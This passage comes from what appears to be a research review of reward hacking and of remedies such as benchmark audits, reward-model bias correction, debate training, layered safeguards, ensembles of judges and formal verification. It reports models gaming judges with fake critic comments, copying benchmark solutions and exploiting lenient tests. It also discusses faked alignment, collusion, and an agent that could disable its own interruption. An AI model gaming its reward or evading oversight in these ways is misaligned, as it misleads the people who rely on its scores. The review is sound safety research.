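*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* repeats the common claim that verifiers are exact in mathematics and code, but also cites an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that 28.5 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, accept an incorrect solution. A test suite can apply its rules exactly even if those rules do not match the task.

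SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to get the rules right. Each problem and its tests come from the same real repair to open-source software. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier collection, and kept 500 that seemed sound. It then re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one.

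*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which its description never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

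OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500. Choosing problems this way also makes the audit better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, since a lenient test is easy to pass. Rajan's audit looked for overly lenient tests, which is one reason the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

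The faults also made success harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a software parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention. OpenAI concluded that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, stopped reporting scores on the set, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

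It later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken. Engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and classified 249 as broken. By then, the best models' success rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

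The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Such tests matter most if developers use them as a reward. Tests that are too strict deny reward to correct work. They also violate an assumption of Moya and colleagues' correction, which is that the verifier accepts every correct answer. A solution can also pass a good test without being the model's own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

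Specialists had therefore checked and trusted a standard but missed many of its errors. This is evidence that an outside standard isn't necessarily easy to get right when it takes the form of a test. But the engineers who found the errors did not need a complete definition of good software. They could read a problem's description, tests and solution, and see that the tests required a name the description didn't mention. Errors in a test suite can be easier to find than errors in a reward that covers a whole task, although finding them here took several people for each problem.

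### Biases in learned judges

Many tasks have no test to run, so developers use a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including some of the best available, and found systematic errors in all of them.

One test of length bias used school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a longer version of the correct answer. A good reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but often favored the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite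 bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers had used their idea of unbiased data as an outside standard, and it led to a new error.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this kind of phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

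Another bias was towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and recorded how often the model favoured the answer that agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
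| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A language model trained on one of these scores could therefore get a higher reward for repeating a user's mistake than for correcting it, even when the reward model ranks the right answer first if the user makes no suggestion. The study did not train language models on the scores, so it does not show how much of the bias they would acquire.

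Fein and colleagues could remove some of the biases cheaply. Much as Wu and Tang found a direction for shortcuts, they used pairs of texts that differed only in the unwanted feature, such as an expression of doubt, to find a direction p, scaled to length 1, in the reward model's internal activations. For each new answer, they then replaced the activation h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along that direction. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between the length of an answer and its score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on texts from outside the set used to find the direction. Across the five models, accuracy on a standard test was 69.3 percent after the length correction, compared with 70.1 percent before.

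This method needs only a short standard, because a designer can write pairs of answers that differ in whether they express doubt, and doesn't have to define a good answer. But the designer has to know about the bias first. The researchers also could not use the method to reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. To remove the bias toward agreement, a reward model would have to use information about who is right, which is much closer to the original problem of defining a good answer.

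### Helping a weaker judge

Designers can try to make a judge's task easier instead of correcting its biases one by one. In debate training, a second player looks for errors in an answer and explains them to the judge. The judge may recognise an error it would not have found alone.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from a language model acting as judge. The problems were competition mathematics questions with known answers, and the researchers used those answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

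One copy of the model in training wrote a solution, and a second copy criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If r was the share of votes in favour, the first copy received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. In the comparison without debate, the judge saw only the solution.

Without a critic, the trained model reached a peak accuracy of 72.6 percent, and its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic that was not taking part. About 90 percent of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and held up for much longer. Training on the known answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

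The gain of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because on a task without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy peaks. If accuracy then stays near its peak, the designers don't have to stop training at the right moment.

In further tests, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and hacking started sooner. When they also let the first player answer the critic, accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved without this extra round, so the debate could make up for some of the judge's weakness. But the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the first player replied with capital letters and accusations.

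The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Designers could notice the growing criticisms and near-constant wins without knowing any correct answers, but they would need some to confirm that the judge was still reliable after the fix.

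Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using the known answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the truth. The judge was hard to convince, perhaps because it changed its votes too rarely or because they were too noisy. Debate therefore still depends on a judge that responds to good arguments more than to bad ones. Kenton and colleagues warn that this may be harder to achieve where there is no objective answer, since persuasive arguments are then harder to tell from sound ones.

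Other evidence is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They think the difference may come from the easier problems and restricted reasoning in that study, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

### When moving the problem is progress

Looking for another standard instead of a correct reward is progress if the new standard is shorter, someone can check it, and training does not optimize against it.

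A short standard leaves less room for mistakes. A homeowner who wants to correct her cleaning robot can check whether the floor is clean, including under the rug. This is much easier than writing a reward that covers every way to hide dirt. But even a yes-or-no judgment can take a lot of work. A doctor may need years of follow-up to tell whether a treatment was right for a patient. The strong reading is therefore most plausible for tasks where judging one result is nearly as hard as defining a good result in general.

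Checking a standard requires evidence from outside it. The engineers who audited the programming tests could compare them with the problem descriptions. A second person can lift the rug after the homeowner has inspected the room. If the two people disagree, at least one is wrong and they can look again. If they agree, the result is more reliable, unless both tend to miss the same things.

The last condition fails most easily. Suppose the homeowner inspects one run in ten, chosen at random, and subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward whenever she finds it has dumped dirt. Looping earns 5.26 and tidying earns 1, so a penalty above about 43 makes looping worse than tidying on average, even though she skips most runs. But if she never looks behind the sofa, a robot that learns to dump its dirt there will never receive the penalty, however large it is.

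Once inspections affect the reward, training favours whatever the inspector misses. To guard against this, the homeowner can do separate inspections in different places and never use the results to train the robot. These inspections would still miss any dirt she cannot recognise, but the robot would not have learned to evade them. But if she used them to choose among hundreds of trained robots, she would again be selecting for whatever they miss.

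## Do layered remedies multiply their protection?

Layered remedies multiply their protection only if they fail independently. If a single fault can defeat all of them, the risk of total failure is at least the chance of that fault, however many layers the designers add. Researchers have found far more shared failures in ordinary software, reward models and language models than independence predicts. Extra layers often still help, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

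### From one in ten to one in ten billion

Engineers call the use of several redundant protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues for it by comparing a single safeguard that fails one time in 100 with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only one time in ten billion. But if they always fail in the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

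Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each layer fails in a share f of cases, and that in a share c a common cause defeats every layer at once. In all other cases the layers fail independently, each with probability p = (f − c)/(1 − c). The probability that all n layers fail is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, then that cause defeats all three layers in 1 percent of cases. Otherwise, each layer fails independently about 9.1 percent of the time, which adds 0.07 percent to the chance that all three fail, for a total of 1.07 percent. If all failures were independent, the total would be 0.1 percent. Adding layers that share the common cause shrinks only the 0.07 percent, so the risk never drops below 1 percent.

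| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | All of 3 layers fail | All of 10 layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With ten layers, a common cause behind just one failure in 100 makes joint failure ten million times as likely as independence would.

Dependence also affects which layer is worth adding. Suppose the designers have one layer that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2 percent risk, so the less reliable layer is the better addition. Dung and Mai argue similarly that research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail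 less often.

### One standard used twice

An outside standard can easily become a common cause of failure, because designers tend to reuse a good one. Suppose a homeowner records herself cleaning, and the designers of a cleaning robot train a clone on the recordings. They then add a KL penalty that keeps the robot near the clone and an anomaly detector that treats the clone's runs as normal. If the homeowner sweeps dirt under the rug, the clone does the same, the penalty discourages the robot from doing anything else, and the detector raises no alarm. Her bad habit defeats all three remedies, whereas a programming error in the detector would disable only the detector.

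Developers of language models can build the same kind of stack without noticing. A KL penalty usually compares the system with its own earlier version, as Miao and colleagues' detector does. If the reward model comes from the same pretrained model, the penalty, the detector and the reward model may all share that model's gaps in knowledge. Similarly, if the same people write the demonstrations and rate the answers, an error they cannot see will get into both the demonstrations and the scores.

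In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) call one version of this problem shared ignorance. They trained a language model and a reward model on data that left out some categories of harm, including environmental damage. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of toxic chemicals without being noticed, and the answer explains how. The reward model gave this answer a high score. The language model assigned it a low probability, though Liu and colleagues suggest this may have had nothing to do with the harm.

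Their remedy is to send people the answers on which the two models disagree most. Feedback on a small number of these answers improved results on two tasks. However, because the method selects for disagreement, it would pass over a harmful answer to which the language model gives a high probability and the reward model a high score. Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume that the original language model is strong and generally trustworthy, but that assumption fails where the two models share a gap in knowledge.

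Remedies can also share a weakness without sharing any data. Inoculation prompting and later training on harmless examples work differently, but Dubiński and colleagues found that bad behaviour could return after either one when a prompt resembled the original training.

### What a search finds

The calculations so far assume that bad behaviour turns up at random, but an optimiser searches for whatever earns the most reward. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10 percent of bad strategies. A bad strategy picked at random passes all three with a probability of 0.1 percent. An optimiser that tries 1,000 of them finds at least one that passes with probability

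1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A fourth independent layer would lower this to about 10 percent, but 10,000 tries would bring it back to 63 percent. Each such layer makes the search ten times as long, which may be enough protection against a slow or expensive search. If the layers share the common cause from the earlier example, a random bad strategy has a 1.07 percent chance of passing, and 100 tries have about a 66 percent chance of finding one that passes.

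Feedback can shorten the search much further. If the optimiser is told which layer blocked it, and can change the part of its strategy that matters to that layer without affecting the rest, it needs about ten tries for each of the three layers, or 30 in total. Guessing all three parts at once takes 1,000 tries on average.

Training a system against a detector gives it feedback too, because the detector becomes part of the reward.

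### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, which long predates language models, several people write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been run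 on several million.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities often failed together, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result.

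Many of the programmers had misunderstood the same things. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle between them either zero or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first also failed. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. The difficulty of the task may therefore have been a common cause of their errors, and keeping the programmers apart could not remove it.

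Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend beyond this one application. The programs were also short, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Supporters of the method objected that stricter development practices would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a later NASA study of 20 programs had used practices close to those their critics recommended, and had also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

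Their reply also contains the best evidence that dependent layers can be worth having. A group of three programs that decides by majority fails when at least two of them fail. In the original experiment, such groups failed at an average rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single programs, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. In the NASA study it cut them by a factor of 30, from 0.006 to 0.0002. Judging by their individual failure rates, voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600 in the original experiment if the programs had failed independently, so dependence took away most of the expected gain.

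### Averaging several reward models

Developers apply the same idea to learned rewards by training several reward models and combining their scores, hoping that when one model overrates an answer, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining them: averaging the scores, using the lowest score, and lowering the average when the models disagree. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When a program chose the highest-scoring of many answers, the last two methods prevented reward hacking. Under reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty.

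*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found a limit to this protection. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as one would expect if a shared origin causes shared errors. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members still made similar errors.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. According to a survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have attached several scoring heads to one shared network, given each member a small set of its own adjustable parameters, and averaged the parameters of several reward models into one. In one comparison, giving each member its own parameters protected against reward hacking better than giving each its own head. These designs save computation by having the members share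 more, so the members may also share more errors.

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from four model families. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. One evaluator was the model being trained, so the panel was not fully separate, but the other three did not change. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a judge that doubts a certain kind of correct answer may train a model to refuse to give such answers, even when it has the knowledge to do so. A jury of judges with the same doubt does not prevent this.

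Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why averaging has this limit. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

v = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four judges cuts the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, four judges cut it only to 62.5 percent, and no number of judges can bring it below 50 percent, because averaging doesn't reduce the errors they share.

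A search then selects for the errors that remain. Suppose a program draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve, and leaving aside errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt, the chosen answer is overrated on average by at most

√(2v · log K).

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and four judges, this limit is 2.1 for 32 answers and 2.9 for 1,000. Even with infinitely many judges, the limit for 1,000 answers would be 2.6. So searching through more answers can easily undo the benefit of adding judges.

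Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by two points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better. This argument works like Everitt and colleagues' mirror world. The result also means that lowering the reward when judges disagree, as some ensembles do, gives no protection against an error that all the judges make.

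In the main experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a small model that was right about 3 percent of the time. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer on 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had a correct answer among the 32. The judge that had done best on earlier problems selected a correct answer on 7.5 percent by itself. Averaged over all the judges and panels, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and reduced overrating by a larger and clearer margin. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average.

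### Language models make the same mistakes

Designers who use one language model to check another often choose a different company's model, assuming it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

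Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This is a problem for layering, because replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may make its failures less independent of the other layers' failures. Kim and colleagues also show that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself.

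Later studies found similar patterns in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

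How much is a panel of such models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answers with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

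All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If judges of this quality made errors independently, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 percent of the time, so a designer would be badly mistaken to treat agreement among nine checkers as near-certainty.

Some of these shared errors may reflect the task more than the models. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority of 100 people can be wrong about an ambiguous sentence. But differences between items in how much people disagreed explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent.

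A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. Kohli's panel was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best single judge on one set of sentences and 0.2 points more accurate on another. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and others that repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using programs written by twelve language models. Voting among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. That study had not yet been peer reviewed.

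Most of these results concern models answering questions, and recognising a bad answer may be easier than producing a good one. They also concern votes, in which weak members can outvote a strong one. When each safeguard can block an action on its own, a weak layer cannot undo a strong layer's block, though it may add false alarms.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask which safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven: developers refuse to pay for safety, capabilities grow very fast or very far, systems learn early to fake good behaviour, AI systems collude, narrow training causes emergent misalignment, judging a task is not much easier than doing it, and good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. They judge whether each condition could make each technique fail.

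| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Trains on a score learned from people's ratings | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Trains on another AI system's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Has two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
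| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the result | 2 | 0 |

By these judgements, a developer who combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation would still face five conditions that could defeat all three. Dung and Mai explain that these techniques need few extra resources because they fit the usual way of training language models, and that they share its weaknesses for the same reason. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only condition the table marks as dangerous for both is bad generalisation from training, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

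The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. It gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether two techniques that share a weakness would fail together in most cases where that weakness matters or in very few. In the table, neither faked good behaviour nor collusion defeats iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. If the text is right, four conditions could defeat the technique, which weakens their argument that it is promising because it has so few weaknesses.

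### Measuring dependence before relying on it

Layers still help when their failures are partly dependent. Three layers that fail together 1.07 percent of the time are about nine times as safe as one layer that fails 10 percent of the time. The danger is that designers may rely on the 0.1 percent that independence would give and, for example, deploy a system they would have held back had they known the real figure. The assumption of independence also has to be correct, and designers can partly check it.

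The direct way to measure the layers' combined protection is to give every layer the same bad cases and count how often all of them miss. Checking the layers in pairs isn't enough. The table shows three ways three layers could perform on 1,000 bad cases.

| | Independent layers | Whenever two miss, the third does too | All three never miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by each layer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
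| Joint misses by each pair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint misses by all three | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Every pair of remedies looks perfectly independent in all three columns, but the number of cases that get past all the remedies ranges from 0 to 10.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2.1 percent. The 5.2 percent estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and its confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The rate of shared failure limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, since every answer available on those problems is wrong.

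When layers produce answers and not just verdicts, designers can also check whether the layers make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs two models several times on each question and pairs each answer from one model with each answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A high share suggests a common misconception, which a vote cannot correct.

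The number of cases limits what such a test can establish. If three layers never miss together in 300 bad cases, the designers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of joint misses is below about 1 percent. They would need about 3,000 cases without a joint miss to support a figure of 0.1 percent, and about 30 billion to support one in ten billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

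Somebody also has to know which cases are bad. Designers can plant hacks or audit real outputs, but Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in the resulting labels look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. A wrong entry in an answer key, for instance, would make it seem that all 67 of Chen's models had failed together. Comparing the judges with two sets of labels can remove this effect, but only if the errors in each set are independent of those in the other and of the judges' errors. Precise estimates also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers for one such estimate and calculated that a useful one would have needed about 100,000.

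The cases must also resemble what the optimiser will find, so the designers have to repeat the test on the trained system's outputs, using cases kept out of training.

When a shared cause of failure is too rare to show up in tests, designers can look for it by examining what each layer depends on. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for faults that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their backups differ. Listing what each of the cleaning robot's remedies relies on would show that all three depend on the homeowner's recordings. The designers could then keep the clone and the penalty but give the detector a new sample of what counts as normal, chosen by someone who checks under the rug.

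## What would count as a complete solution?

Researchers have defended at least four standards for calling the problem of a misspecified reward solved. One requires the system to have the complete true reward. Another requires a proof that the system meets a formal specification. A third requires the system to help people correct errors in its aims, and a fourth requires its developers to show that the remaining risk is small, under assumptions that somebody has checked. Each standard still depends on something being correct, ranging from a complete account of what people want to a list of claims that engineers can test one at a time.

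### The true reward in full

A system that maximised the true reward could not hack it, because hacking requires a gap between the true reward and the proxy. Much research on reward learning aims to build such a system. Inverse reward design, for example, tries to infer the true reward from the written one.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that there may be no such reward. In their account, a person starts with expectations, which are states she wants the robot to reach or avoid. She then writes a reward that she thinks will make the robot meet those expectations. Her choice depends on her beliefs about the environment, which may be false.

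In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One ends the task in a safe state and the other in an unsafe state. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward she would accept has to favour the switch she believes to be safe, so a robot that maximises it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that made the robot press the other switch would look wrong to her. This example proves their theorem that, in some cases, no reward is both acceptable to the person and correct in the real environment.

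The example depends on the reward being for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could write a reward of 1 for ending in the safe state, she would accept it, and a robot that knew which switch was which would press the correct one. A defender of the first standard can reply that a true reward should score outcomes and leave the choice of actions to the robot. This is a good reply for tasks with a clear end state. It helps less when the person leaves an outcome out of the reward because she thinks it can't happen, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's example of a robot that jumps onto a table.

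Another proposed target is a system that finds a policy meeting the person's expectations in the real environment, or recognises that no such policy exists. Using the environment as the person believes it to be, the program identifies states that no optimal policy would visit, which may be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy would visit, which may be goals. It then searches the real environment for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals. If it finds none, it asks the person about the states blocking a solution, for instance whether the robot really has to avoid a certain square.

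This method can separate the household from the factory by what each owner believed when writing the reward, although both give the cleaning robot a reward of 1 per pick-up. Suppose the homeowner wrongly believes that the bin locks once dirt is inside, and the program counts dumped dirt as a separate state from the original heap. No policy reaches the dumped-dirt state in the environment she imagines, so the program treats it as possibly forbidden and has the robot collect once and wait. The factory's owner knows that the robot can dump dirt, so every policy he expects passes through that state.

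Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the program on five kinds of grid task in which the person's beliefs were slightly wrong. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid, and never took more than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison favours the new method, since only it could ask questions and the answers it received were always correct. Their guarantee also needs a small repair, because the published constraint requires the robot to visit each goal state zero or more times, which every policy does.

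The larger limitation is that the designers have to know what the person believes. The program assumes that she foresees every optimal policy, so if she knew that the robot could dump dirt but overlooked the loop, the program would infer that she wanted dumped dirt. Inverse reward design fails in the same way because it also relies on a normative assumption, in its case about how people write rewards.

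### A proof against a formal specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard that doesn't require anyone to find the true reward. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show that a violation is impossible or only that its probability is below some bound.

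A proof is appealing because it covers every case in the model, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. With a proof, a strong optimiser could search millions of strategies for a failure that the tests missed and find none, provided the model includes everything the optimiser can do.

For the cleaning robot, the specification might be that a clean floor stays clean. In the two-state world, collecting once and then waiting provably meets this specification, and looping does not. But if the real room also contains a plant pot, the robot might tip it over, which the model does not include. The floor would then be dirty even though the proof was still valid.

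A small error in the model can also matter a great deal over a long run. Let δ be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event in the next step. Over T steps,

actual risk ≤ proven risk + Tδ.

With a proven risk of one in a million, a δ of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the actual risk could be as high as 10 percent. It may be much lower, but the proof no longer guarantees that. To rely on the one-in-a-million figure, the designers would need a δ of about one in ten billion, and they would have to establish it by measuring the world because a proof alone cannot establish it.

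The specification can be wrong too. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification, so she has to add the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone who reads the specification carefully can find this mistake, which is one advantage of writing a specification in a few lines instead of spreading it across a reward and a training process.

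A rule against unnecessary damage is harder to specify. Leike and colleagues built a board on which an agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can move it again. They want the agent to take the longer route. One general rule would penalise any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is easy to specify, but Leike and colleagues point out that when doing nothing has a bad result, the agent may have a reason to finish its task and then restore that result. A cleaning robot with this penalty might collect the dirt, earn its reward and put the dirt back.

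Measuring from a past state that somebody judged desirable avoids this problem, but depends on that judgement. Another option, penalising only what the agent cannot undo, protects the box in the corner. It would still allow the cleaning robot's loop, because the robot can always pick the dirt up again.

Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a safety specification, unlike a reward, only has to exclude unacceptable results, not rank all the others, and that designers can make it stricter than necessary. Designers can also use a world model that allows for a range of possibilities wherever knowledge is poor, though this rules out some safe systems. The reply is most convincing for software, where the definition of the programming language supplies most of the world model, but nobody has a comparable definition of a household, let alone an economy.

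### A system that helps to correct its aims

The first two standards require the designers to get something right before the system runs, while the third allows mistakes as long as the system helps the designers correct them.

An ordinary reward-maximising agent has no reason to correct a faulty reward, because it evaluates every change, including a correction, by the reward it already has. Leike and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a warehouse robot that has to pass through a corridor where people interrupt it half the time. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. If interrupted, it stays where it is and keeps losing a point per step until the 100-step episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions.

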